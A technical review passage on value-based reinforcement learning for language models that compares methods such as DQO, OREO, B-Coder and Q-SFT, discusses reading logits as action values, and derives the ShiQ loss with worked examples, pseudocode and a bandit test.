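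OREO adds a KL penalty, computed over the whole vocabulary at each prefix, to stabilise training. DQO multiplies each response's losses by an importance-sampling weight, the usual probability ratio capped at $e \approx 2.72$. Ji and colleagues justify the weight by pointing out that, although the equation holds for text from any source, away from the optimum the value loss fits an average over the stored responses, which differs from the average over the policy's own. In their tests, dropping the weight from the policy loss lowered the score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by at least 3.8 percentage points. Clavier and colleagues object that such weights tend to have high variance. Also, as training makes a wrong answer unlikely, its weight falls towards zero, which reduces the influence of the failures that make this kind of data valuable.

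DQO can also replace part of $G_t$ with the value network's predictions for later prefixes, a common way to reduce noise in reinforcement learning. Even a small share of these predictions lowered accuracy on GSM8K by more than four points, evidently because the learned values were a worse guide than what happened in the rest of the response.

The values were still informative. Ji and colleagues show them along one wrong solution from the training set, in which the model sets two unequal numbers of baseball cards equal to each other. The predictions stay between 0.60 and 0.80 up to the mistake, then fall to 0.10 and 0.001. A little later they climb back to 0.47, although the model has not corrected the error. Such imperfect values can still help during generation. OREO can generate several possible next steps for each unfinished solution and continue from those with the highest values. This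 search is optional, since ordinary sampling requires only the policy.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *B-Coder*, had earlier combined a value head with the model's logits in a method for writing programs. Their action value is

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\big(\ell(s,a) - \max_{a'} \ell(s,a')\big) + V(s).$$

The part in brackets rates tokens against each other and is never positive, and $V$ sets the overall level. Sampling from the softmax of $Q/\alpha$ gives exactly the original model's probabilities at the start of training, whatever $V$ is. But an untrained $V$ makes the Bellman residual large, and the gradients that repair it can wreck the useful differences between tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore freeze the logits and train $V$ first. They then freeze this $V$ and train the logits together with a small correction to it, using the loss

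$$\big(r_t + \gamma\,\mathrm{sg}[Q(s_{t+1},\hat a_{t+1})] - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2,$$

in which $\hat a_{t+1}$ is the token that the pre-trained model considers most likely at the next prefix. Classical Q-learning would take the token with the highest action value instead, and in a large vocabulary that token may owe its rank to an error nobody has had data to correct. B-Coder's choice is safer and less ambitious, because the values describe what happens if the old model finishes the program. Two further terms raise the probability of human-written solutions and hold the advantages of their tokens near zero, the highest level the formula allows. Without the initialisation and the cautious target, performance fell steadily even on the training problems.

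The gains were small. On APPS, a set of programming-contest problems, B-Coder's first submission was correct 2.3% of the time, against 2.2% for CodeRL, the policy-gradient model it started from. B-Coder used its own values to choose that submission from 256 candidates. When Yu and colleagues ranked CodeRL's programs with the same values, the success rate of the first choice rose by about 0.7 points to roughly 2.1%, so much of the benefit seems to come from selecting programs rather than writing better ones.

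| Method | Trained | Loaded to generate text | What the values estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Imitation model; value network | Both | Return of nearly the best tokens in the data |
| Q♯ | Value network | Reference model and value network | Optimal soft value |
| B-Coder | Policy; value heads | Policy, plus value heads for ranking | Return if the pre-trained model continues with its likeliest tokens |
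| DQO, OREO | Policy; value network | Policy, plus value network for search | Optimal soft value, if both losses reach zero everywhere |

### Token probabilities as values

A new value head starts with random weights, so none of what the model learned about likely next tokens carries over to it directly. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suspect that this is one reason Q-learning often does no better than supervised fine-tuning on language tasks. They also blame the squared-error loss, which tends to become unstable in large networks when its targets keep changing. Their method avoids both problems by storing the action values in the token probabilities.

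The method requires total rewards between 0 and 1. For each stored token it computes a target

$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{\bar p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_b(a' \mid s')},$$

where $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the trained model. It then minimises a weighted version of the ordinary next-token loss,

$$-\,w \ln p(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{1-w}{n-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} \ln p(a' \mid s),$$

with $n$ for the size of the vocabulary. At $w = 1$ this is plain supervised fine-tuning. At $w = 0$ the loss spreads the probability evenly over all the other tokens.

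Suppose a token follows a certain prefix in 20% of the data and leads to success half the time. Supervised fine-tuning would give it a probability of 0.2. Q-SFT gives it about 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and dividing by the behaviour policy's 0.2 recovers the action value of 0.5. This is also why the target contains a division. Hong and colleagues prove that, with exact targets, the trained probability satisfies

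$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; p(a \mid s) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

for every token whose action value is at least $1/(n-1)$. The probability therefore never overstates the value of such a token.

The guarantee is loose for rare tokens. If a token is certain to succeed but appears in only one of a thousand stored responses, its probability may lie anywhere from 0.001 to 1. The raw probabilities can also rank tokens wrongly. A token with a 60% share of the data and an action value of 0.5 gets a probability of about 0.30, while one with a 5% share and an action value of 1 gets about 0.05. Correcting the ranking requires dividing by the behaviour policy's probability, which takes a second model.

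Division also causes errors when the denominator is tiny. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a leftover probability of 0.9 split evenly gives each unseen token about 0.000009. If the behaviour model assigns one of them 0.000001, the ratio is 9, although no return can exceed 1. Because the target takes a maximum, it selects these overestimates unless something caps them.

Clavier and colleagues set a stricter requirement for their own loss, that its minimiser be the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective. Q-SFT does not meet this requirement, because its target takes a hard maximum over next tokens and contains neither β nor a penalty for leaving the reference model. In the earlier two-token example, the hard maximum values the prefix A at 2 and B at 1, while their soft values are 1.434 and 1. Even if the hard-maximum values were learned perfectly, reweighting the reference model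 by their exponentials would start with A 73% of the time, while the optimal policy does so 61% of the time. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants the highest reward, but it does matter if β is supposed to control how far the model moves from the reference.

### Logits as values

Unlike a probability, a logit can be any number, and the softmax already has the form of the optimal policy. Suppose $\beta\ell(s,a)$ is the action value, including the reference model's log-probability. Then $\beta v_\ell(s)$ is the value of the prefix, and $\ell(s,a) - v_\ell(s)$ is the log-probability of the token. A single network therefore provides every term in the path consistency equation, and generation uses ordinary sampling.

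Guo and colleagues used this idea for text generation in 2022. Their soft Q-learning method, as Clavier and colleagues describe it, applies path consistency to the logits. With a regulariser that rewards randomness and has a strength of 1, the loss for one token is

$$\big(v_{\bar\ell}(s_t) - v_{\bar\ell}(s_{t+1}) - r_t + \ln \pi_\ell(a_t \mid s_t)\big)^2,$$

where the bar marks a target network, a delayed copy of the model that keeps the values from shifting too quickly. Clavier and colleagues consider the copy unnecessary, and at the size of current models it is an expensive precaution.

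Rafailov and colleagues supply a theoretical basis with a lemma: in text generation, under mild assumptions, each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal action-value function, and vice versa. Going from rewards to values is the backward induction from the last token. Going from values to rewards is a matter of rearranging the Bellman equation. With the reference term counted in $Q$, as in their notation,

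$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) - V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \beta \ln \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s',a')/\beta\big).$$

Any numbers inserted for $Q$ yield a reward. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft action-value function for some reward function. This also holds for a network with random weights. The lemma therefore guarantees that one can search for the right values by training the logits, but it does not show that the logits hold those values before training.

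Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the stronger claim that ordinary next-token training already puts them there. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. One such method looks for the action values that maximise

$$\sum_t \Big[Q(s_t,a_t) - \ln \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s_t,a')\Big]$$

over the examples, with the regularisation strength set to 1. If one writes $\ell$ for $Q$, each term is the log-probability of the observed token. Next-token training maximises the same quantity, so the logits it produces are a solution. Substituting them into the Bellman equation gives what Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward, $\ell(s,a) - v_\ell(s')$. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence between supervised fine-tuning and inverse soft Q-learning.

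The sum of the endogenous reward over a response is

$$\ln \pi(y \mid x) + v_\ell(x).$$

The second term depends only on the prompt, so for any given prompt the endogenous reward ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. The quality of that ranking depends on the training text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists as an assumption behind the result that the data consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. This is plausible for a carefully edited set of solutions but much less so for web pages, where a common mistake can easily appear more often than the correct answer.

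Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the preferences implied by the endogenous reward can differ from the true ones. With a regularisation strength of 1, the bound is half the response length times the model's largest error in any log-probability. The difference can never exceed 1, so for a response of 1,000 tokens the bound is informative only if every log-probability is accurate to within 0.002. Their experiments are more persuasive. The endogenous reward outperformed a language model prompted to act as a judge, and in some cases it beat reward models trained on human preferences, so likelihood evidently contains information about quality. But rankings of responses to the same prompt do not depend on $v_\ell(x)$, so these experiments cannot show that the logits have the right level.

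### The constant that next-token training leaves free

The difficulty in reading logits as action values is their overall level. Adding a constant to every logit at a prefix changes the log-partition but not the probabilities, so it has no effect on the next-token loss. The inverse reinforcement learning objective does not change either, because the constant appears in both of its terms and cancels. Next-token training is therefore compatible with infinitely many sets of action values, one for each choice of constants.

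To see how this affects the implied rewards in the two-token example, suppose the logits represent the optimal values exactly, with β = 1, and we add 10 to both logits after the prefix A.

| Quantity | Original logits | After adding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a second A | 88% | 88% |
| Value of the prefix A | 1.434 | 11.434 |
| Implied reward for the first A | 0 | −10 |
| Implied reward for a second A | 2 | 12 |
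| Implied reward for B after A | 0 | 10 |
| Total for AA and for AB | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The shift moves reward from one token to the next without changing each response's total. A shift at the prompt would raise every response's total equally. Neither shift changes the policy, so the text a model writes can't show which set of values is right. A value function is meant to compare prefixes, but logits can only be meaningfully compared at the same prefix, where their differences are differences in log-probability.

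Rafailov and colleagues mention this free parameter and accept that the sequence of values it produces may not be smooth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards lead to the same expert behaviour, so they prove results about preferences and not about the reward itself. Still, readers can easily take the claim that a language model "is" an action-value function to mean more than the two papers have shown.

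An additional term in the training loss could determine the level of the logits. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) rewrites inverse soft Q-learning as next-token training plus a regulariser on temporal differences, the gaps between the value estimates at successive prefixes. This regulariser depends on the constants. Standard pre-training has no such term, so the level of an ordinary model's logits is a by-product of its initialisation and optimiser.

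The constants start to matter as soon as training uses a Bellman loss, which subtracts the value of one prefix from that of the next. Clavier and colleagues consider the case in which every reward is zero and the model starts as a copy of the reference model. Nothing needs to change, since the reference model is already optimal. Yet if one uses the logits directly as action values, the loss at the start is

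$$\beta^2 \sum_t \big(v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1}) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)^2,$$

with $v_{\text{ref}}$ set to zero after the last token. This is positive unless all the log-partitions happen to be zero, so the first updates repair arbitrary levels and are likely to disturb the policy on the way. The effect need not be small. At β = 0.1, log-partitions that differ by 10 between neighbouring prefixes create the same error as one full unit of reward, the difference between a right and a wrong answer. B-Coder's separate training stage for $V$ was an early answer to this problem, and ShiQ, the method of Clavier and colleagues, instead measures the logits against those of the reference model.

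ReVal, the method in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), takes its justification for a single network from Li and colleagues. The paper notes that the logits represent action values only "up to a state-dependent transformation", but then describes the pre-trained logits as a well-initialised action-value function already available from pre-training, which goes further than the proof allows. The loss does not depend on this claim, because it subtracts the reference model's log-partition at the prompt and so removes the arbitrary starting level. The method only needs logits that can be trained to represent action values, and the lemma from Rafailov and colleagues is enough for that.

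### Language models as implicit reward models

A language model that can represent a reward may not learn one that works on new text. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to score a response with a language model. An explicit reward model applies a linear head to the network's hidden representation, the internal vector it computes for the prompt and response. An implicit one uses $\beta\ln(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, the quantity inside the DPO loss. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss.

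The implicit models misranked responses more often on new examples of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, they matched or outperformed the explicit models. Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how training changes each score. An explicit model's score depends mainly on the hidden representation, which tends to be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit model's score depends on the particular tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

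They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models perform poorly because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to tell whether a list of points forms a closed route that visits every point in a network exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but wrote no valid routes. A theorem accounts for this by showing that an implicit model can separate right from wrong answers by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of right answers grows by no more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. For example, if the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a model trained with β = 0.1 can reach a margin of 1 and still succeed only about once in 45,000 attempts.

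These results weaken the case for using a language model's probabilities as a ready-made measure of quality. They do not affect the constant-shift problem, because a log-probability ratio is the same whatever constants the logits contain. They also do not contradict the lemma, which concerns what logits can represent, not how they generalise. Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs and measured how well the models rank given responses, so a model trained with a Bellman loss could still write better text than its competitors. The mechanism is still a reason for caution, because action values stored in logits also reach the loss through particular tokens, whereas the value networks of ILQL, DQO and OREO read the hidden representation, as an explicit reward model does. If the weakness carries over, a separate value network would have an advantage to weigh against the extra memory it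 needs, but none of these studies compared the two under a Bellman loss. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a method, Q-RM, that trains a dedicated model to output an action value for each token and uses another model to generate text, even when the data consists of preferences.

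## How ShiQ turns the Bellman equation into a loss on logits

ShiQ (Shifted-Q) trains a language model so that its logits become action values with a definite level. Clavier and colleagues, who presented it at NeurIPS 2025, start from the most obvious Bellman loss and rewrite the underlying equation three times. Every version has the same optimal policy, but the later ones suit a large pre-trained model much better. The formulas below use a discount of 1 and set the value after the last token to zero.

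### The obvious loss and its difficulties

Suppose the network's output $q(s,a)$ is meant to be the action value. For each stored response, one can square the amount by which the soft Bellman equation fails at each token:

$$L_1(q) = \sum_t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + V_q(s_{t+1}) - q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2, \qquad V_q(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\big(q(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Training minimises the average of this sum over the dataset. If the dataset contains every response the reference model could write, only the optimal action values bring the loss to zero. Real datasets fall far short of this, so the theorem identifies the loss's target but does not predict the result of a training run. The same condition applies to all the later versions.

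The network appears twice in each error, once as $q(s_t,a_t)$ and once inside $V_q(s_{t+1})$. Clavier and colleagues backpropagate through both terms, whereas deep Q-learning usually computes the second with a delayed copy of the network.

Even a perfectly trained $q$ would be awkward to use, because the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(q(s,a)/\beta)$. Generating text therefore requires running both the trained model and the reference model at every token, with the same $\beta$ as in training. Common decoding methods, such as sampling at a lower temperature or only from the most likely tokens, would have to use the combined distribution.

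The reference model's logits are also a bad first guess for $q$, because inserting them into the formula gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{1+1/\beta}$, which counts the reference model's preferences more than once. If the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and β = 0.1, this policy would choose the likelier token 98.9% of the time before any training.

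Finally, a reward at the end of the response reaches earlier tokens slowly, because each error compares a token only with the prefix right after it. The three rewrites address these difficulties in order.

### Absorbing the reference probabilities

The remedy for generation is a change of variable. Let

$$g(s,a) = \frac{q(s,a)}{\beta} + \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s).$$

Then $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(q/\beta)$ is simply $\exp g$, so the optimal policy is the ordinary softmax of $g$. The value simplifies too, as $V_q(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \exp g(s,a) = \beta v_g(s)$. Substituting both into the Bellman equation gives

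$$r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\big(v_g(s_{t+1}) + \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - g(s_t,a_t)\big) = 0,$$

and the second loss, $L_2(g)$, squares the left side at every token. Training still needs the reference model, but only for the log-probability of the token that actually occurs. After training, one can discard the reference model and β and sample from the trained model like any other.

Clavier and colleagues point out that earlier reinforcement learning work used the same substitution. The substitution's value is mostly practical, and they did not test a version without it because of the compute required.

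In the two-token example, the optimal scores at the prompt are 0.741 for A and 0.307 for B. Their softmax gives A the required probability of 60.7%, and their log-partition, 1.240, is the soft value of the prompt.

### Subtracting the reference log-partition

The natural starting point is now $g = \ell_{\text{ref}}$, which makes the policy equal to the reference model. But because the level of the reference logits is arbitrary, the loss there is generally positive even when all rewards are zero and the policy doesn't need to change.

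In the two-token example with all rewards and reference logits set to zero, the log-partition is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at the prompt and after either first token. The first token's error is zero because the log-partitions before and after it are equal. The second token's error is −0.693 because the value after the end of the response is fixed at zero. The loss is therefore (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48 for every response.

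With this loss, one gradient step of size 0.1 on a stored AA lowers the logit of the second A from 0 to −0.139 and its probability from 50% to 46.5%, although there is no reason in the data to avoid that token. If AA and AB were equally common, their effects on the policy would cancel. In a real dataset, most prefixes occur with only one continuation, so the effect usually isn't cancelled.

Setting the initial logits to $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ would solve the problem, because their log-partition is always zero. This would be easy with a small table of values, but a language model computes its logits from billions of shared weights, and retraining those weights just to shift the logits at every prefix would be a substantial task in itself.

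Clavier and colleagues therefore change the reward. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the added terms for a complete response sum to minus the potential of the prompt. Every response to a prompt receives the same total bonus, so the optimal policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other added reward can make a different policy optimal, unless it only rescales the original reward by a positive factor.

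ShiQ uses the potential $\Phi(s) = -\beta v_{\text{ref}}(s)$. The shaped reward is

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1}) + \beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_t).$$

Put this in place of $r$ in the equation for $g$, and write $\ell$ for the logits that solve the new equation. The terms $\beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)$ and $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ combine into $\beta \ell_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)$, which leaves

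$$\beta\big(\ell(s_t,a_t) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)\big) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\big(v_\ell(s_{t+1}) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The model now has to learn only differences from the reference model. If the rewards are zero and $\ell = \ell_{\text{ref}}$, both sides of the equation are zero, whatever the reference model's log-partitions are. This property is called calibrated initialisation. The squared error of the equation is the third loss, $L_3(\ell)$, which starts at 0 instead of 0.48 in the example with zero rewards.

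With the original rewards and β = 1, the solutions before and after shaping are as follows.

| Prefix | Logit of A, before shaping | Logit of B, before shaping | Log-partition, before shaping | Logit of A, after shaping | Logit of B, after shaping | Log-partition, after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.741 | 0.307 | 1.240 | 1.434 | 1 | 1.933 |
| A | 1.307 | −0.693 | 1.434 | 2 | 0 | 2.127 |
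| B | 0.307 | 0.307 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.693 |

Shaping raises every logit by ln 2, which leaves the policy unchanged. The prompt's log-partition becomes 1.933, which is $V(\text{prompt}) + \ln 2$, and subtracting the reference log-partition recovers $V(\text{prompt}) = 1.240$. Because the reference logits are 0, the shaped logits equal the action values, which are 1.434 for starting with A and 2 for following it with another A.

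In general, $\beta(\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})$ equals $Q$ at the optimum, and $\beta(v_\ell - v_{\text{ref}})$ equals $V$. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the difference between current and reference logits as proportional to the action values under KL-regularised reinforcement learning. For logits that merely produce the optimal policy, this holds only up to an arbitrary additive constant at each prefix, which the shaped equation removes.

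$V(\text{prompt})$ is the scaled logarithm of a sum over all possible responses, but it can equal the difference between two log-partitions that sum only over single tokens and require no search through responses. The equality holds only once training has put the value of all a first token's continuations into that token's logit.

### Why changing the reward works like changing the start

This use of shaping builds on an older result. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning programs that store their action values in a table. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives no extra rewards but starts with each action value higher by the state's potential. Given the same sequence of experiences, both make the same updates. Their values for every action at a state therefore continue to differ by that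 state's potential, so a softmax policy behaves identically in both cases.

Wiewiora concluded that when values are stored in a table, one should simply choose better initial values. ShiQ applies the equivalence in the opposite direction and changes the reward, because in a language model the reward is easier to change than the initial values.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same samples. Learning from a fixed dataset meets this condition, but a network, unlike a table, shares weights between prefixes. For ShiQ, one can check the equivalence directly by inserting $g(s,a) = \ell(s,a) - v_{\text{ref}}(s)$ into $L_2$, which gives $L_3(\ell)$ term by term. Because $v_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen model, the gradients with respect to the weights are also the same.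 Training with the shaped loss is therefore identical to training with the unshaped loss on a network whose outputs start at $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Shaping can also be ineffective if it does not match the initial values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25×25 grid and found that learning speed still depended heavily on the initial action values. ShiQ avoids a mismatch at zero reward because the potential and the initial logits come from the same reference model.

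However, calibration at zero reward does not extend to other constant rewards. If every response earns a reward of 1, the reference model is still optimal, but the shaped loss is no longer zero at the start. The model first has to learn that the value of each prefix is 1, and its policy can change in the process. At β = 0.01, the log-partitions would have to rise by 100 to represent that value. A reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it does affect how far the logits must move to reach it. Subtracting a typical score from all rewards would shorten that distance.

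### Summing to the end of the response

Rewards still propagate slowly to earlier tokens. For example, if a stored sequence AA has a reward of 2 at the end, the shaped one-step loss starts with an error of 2 at the second token and none at the first. One gradient step of size 0.1 raises the second A's logit to 0.4. This raises the value of the prefix A by less, to 0.22, because the log-partition weights each logit by its token's probability. The first token now has an error, but it is only 0.22.

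If a separate logit were stored for every prefix and token, the logit for the first token of a 1,000-token response would not change until the thousandth update. Clavier and colleagues expect networks to behave similarly. The exact count does not apply to a network, because changing the weights for the last token also affects earlier prefixes, but nothing ensures that those effects are in the right direction. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) also rejects a one-step loss on logits when the only reward comes at the end, and uses a response-level loss from Yuan and colleagues instead.

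Path consistency provides the repair. A logit is the token's log-probability plus the log-partition, so $\ell(s_t,a_t) = \ln \pi_\ell(a_t \mid s_t) + v_\ell(s_t)$, and the same holds for the reference model. Inserting both into the shaped equation and rearranging gives

$$\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big) - \beta\big(v_\ell(s_{t+1}) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\big) = r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

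The left side is the value before the token minus the value after it. Adding these equations from position $t$ to the last position $T$ cancels all the values in between:

$$\beta\big(v_\ell(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big) = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\left(r(s_k,a_k) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}\right).$$

The paper states this theorem with the index $t$ instead of $k$ on the reward and the probabilities inside the sum. Taken literally, the sum would count token $t$ once for every remaining position and leave out the later tokens. The paper's loss has the correct index.

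Summing equations can lose information, so Clavier and colleagues prove that the new equation still determines the logits. The proof starts at the last token, where the sum has a single term and is the one-step equation. At any earlier position, subtracting the equation for $t+1$ from the equation for $t$ gives the one-step equation. Logits that satisfy the summed equation at every position of every possible response are therefore optimal.

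Nachum and colleagues had already tried using a single model for both policy and values in 2017, in a method called Unified Path Consistency Learning. Their equation could stop after a fixed number of steps and use the model's value estimate there, whereas ShiQ always continues to the end. They found that using different learning rates for the value and policy parts of the gradient helped. ShiQ's loss doesn't have separate rates, which makes it simpler to implement, but the balance between the two parts then depends on β.

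Continuing to the end also removes one source of drift in the learning target. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rejects the idea of storing action values in a language model's own parameters as unstable, because the learning target drifts as the policy changes and the updates tend to diverge. That objection applies most directly to one-step losses, which use the model's estimate at the next prefix as part of the target. ShiQ's final equation contains no later value estimate, but some drift remains because it includes the log-probabilities of later tokens, which change during training.

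### The final loss

When the reward $R(x,y)$ comes only at the end, the sum of the remaining rewards is $R(x,y)$ at every position. Writing $y_{\ge t}$ for the response from token $t$ onwards, the error $e_t$ at each position and the loss are

$$e_t = R(x,y) - \beta\big(v_\ell(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)}, \qquad L_{\text{ShiQ}}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2\Big].$$

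Each squared term compares two estimates of how good a prefix is. The first is the reward the response eventually received, minus the penalty for the tokens after the prefix. The second is the value currently stored in the logits.

The optimal logits from the table make every term zero, even for the bad response AB.

At the start of training, all the log-ratios and stored values are zero, so the error at each position equals the reward. The error is 2 at both positions of AA, 1 at both positions of BA and BB, and 0 at both positions of AB. The first update therefore raises the first token of AA by 0.4, the same amount by which the one-step loss raised the last token. AB has no effect until the other responses have raised the stored values. After that, its reward is lower than predicted, so the loss pushes its tokens down. Similarly, when rewards are 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing until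 the model has learned something from the successes.

In pseudocode, one training step is:

```text
input: a batch of prompts x, responses y and rewards R

for each response in the batch:
    L     = trained model's logits at every position of y
    L_ref = reference model's logits at the same positions (no gradient)

    for each position t:
        v[t]     = logsumexp(L[t])
        v_ref[t] = logsumexp(L_ref[t])
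        ratio[t] = (L[t, y[t]] - v[t]) - (L_ref[t, y[t]] - v_ref[t])

    for t from the last position back to the first:
        tail[t]  = ratio[t] + tail[t+1]        # tail after the end is 0
        error[t] = R - beta * tail[t] - beta * (v[t] - v_ref[t])

loss = sum of all error[t]^2 / number of response tokens in the batch
update the trained model by gradient descent on loss
```

If individual tokens or turns have rewards, the sum of the rewards from position $t$ onwards replaces `R` in the error, and nothing else changes.

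Like DPO, the calculation needs one pass through each model per response and no value network. If the dataset is fixed, one can run the reference model in advance and store each token's log-probability and log-partition. Dividing by the number of tokens is standard in supervised fine-tuning.

Long responses carry more weight in this loss, since each token adds a squared error. Within a response, later tokens also receive more of the gradient than earlier ones, because ShiQ omits the stop-gradient that DQO and OREO use to avoid this imbalance.

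### Versions with a step left out

Clavier and colleagues define three reduced versions of ShiQ to measure what each part contributes. In their notation, the slash means "without".

ShiQ/init leaves out the shaping, so the stored value in each error is $\beta v_\ell(s_t)$ instead of $\beta(v_\ell(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t))$. It is close to the soft Q-learning loss of Guo and colleagues, but it uses a KL penalty instead of their reward for randomness and has no delayed copy of the model. In theory it has the same optimal policy as ShiQ, but training starts from a worse point. Summing to the end of the response makes shaping more important. With zero rewards, each error in the one-step loss is the difference between neighbouring log-partitions, which is small if they are similar, while each error in ShiQ/init is an entire log-partition. In the two-token example, this raises the initial loss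 from 0.48 to 0.96, because the first token now also has an error of −0.693. If the log-partition were 10 at every prefix of a 1,000-token response, the one-step loss would have an error only at the last token, while ShiQ/init would have one at every token.

ShiQ/ms keeps the shaping but leaves out the multi-step sum. Its loss is $L_3$, so it has calibrated initialisation but passes rewards back one token at a time. Clavier and colleagues also use it to represent earlier one-step methods such as B-Coder, although B-Coder has a different architecture and target, and a separate stage for training values. A poor result for ShiQ/ms would therefore be evidence against one-step losses, but not necessarily against B-Coder as a whole.

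ShiQ/tk keeps only the error at the prompt:

$$L_{\text{ShiQ/tk}}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(R(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\big(v_\ell(x) - v_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

This is a response-level loss. With a discount of 1 and full coverage, any logits that minimise it still give the optimal policy. This follows because setting the error to zero and solving for $\pi_\ell(y \mid x)$ gives the reference probability times $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a factor that depends only on the prompt, which is the known formula for the optimal policy.

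The logits are no longer unique, though. ShiQ/tk uses a log-partition only at the prompt, so adding 10 to both logits after the prefix A does not change the loss. It would change the full ShiQ loss, which also has an error term at that prefix. A model trained with ShiQ/tk can therefore have the right policy without learning the values of unfinished responses.

### A bandit with three choices

Clavier and colleagues first tested the loss on a bandit, a problem with a single decision and an immediate reward. Its three options, or arms, give rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$, so the arms have probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

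The data consisted of 10,000 pairs of arms and their rewards. One of the two sampling distributions had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the arms, and the other had 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The worst arm was by far the most likely under both, so a method that imitated the data would do badly. The comparison included DPO and Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), which fits the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The measure was regret, the amount by which a policy's KL-regularised objective falls short of the optimum.

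ShiQ, ShiQ/init and CoPG all converged to the optimal policy, ShiQ slightly faster than the other two. The skewed data did not prevent ShiQ from converging because, with only one decision, the error for arm $a$ reduces to $R(a) - \beta(\ell(a) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(a))$. Each arm's logit is fitted separately to that arm's reward, so the sampling frequencies affect how quickly a logit reaches its target but not the target itself. The optimal logits are 5, 4 and 2 above the reference logits.

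The small speed advantage is weak evidence that shaping helps. Since the reference policy is uniform and there are no later prefixes, leaving out the shaping shifts the three target logits by the same constant. The bandit experiment can't show whether the multi-step sum helps, because ShiQ and ShiQ/ms are the same loss when a response has one step.

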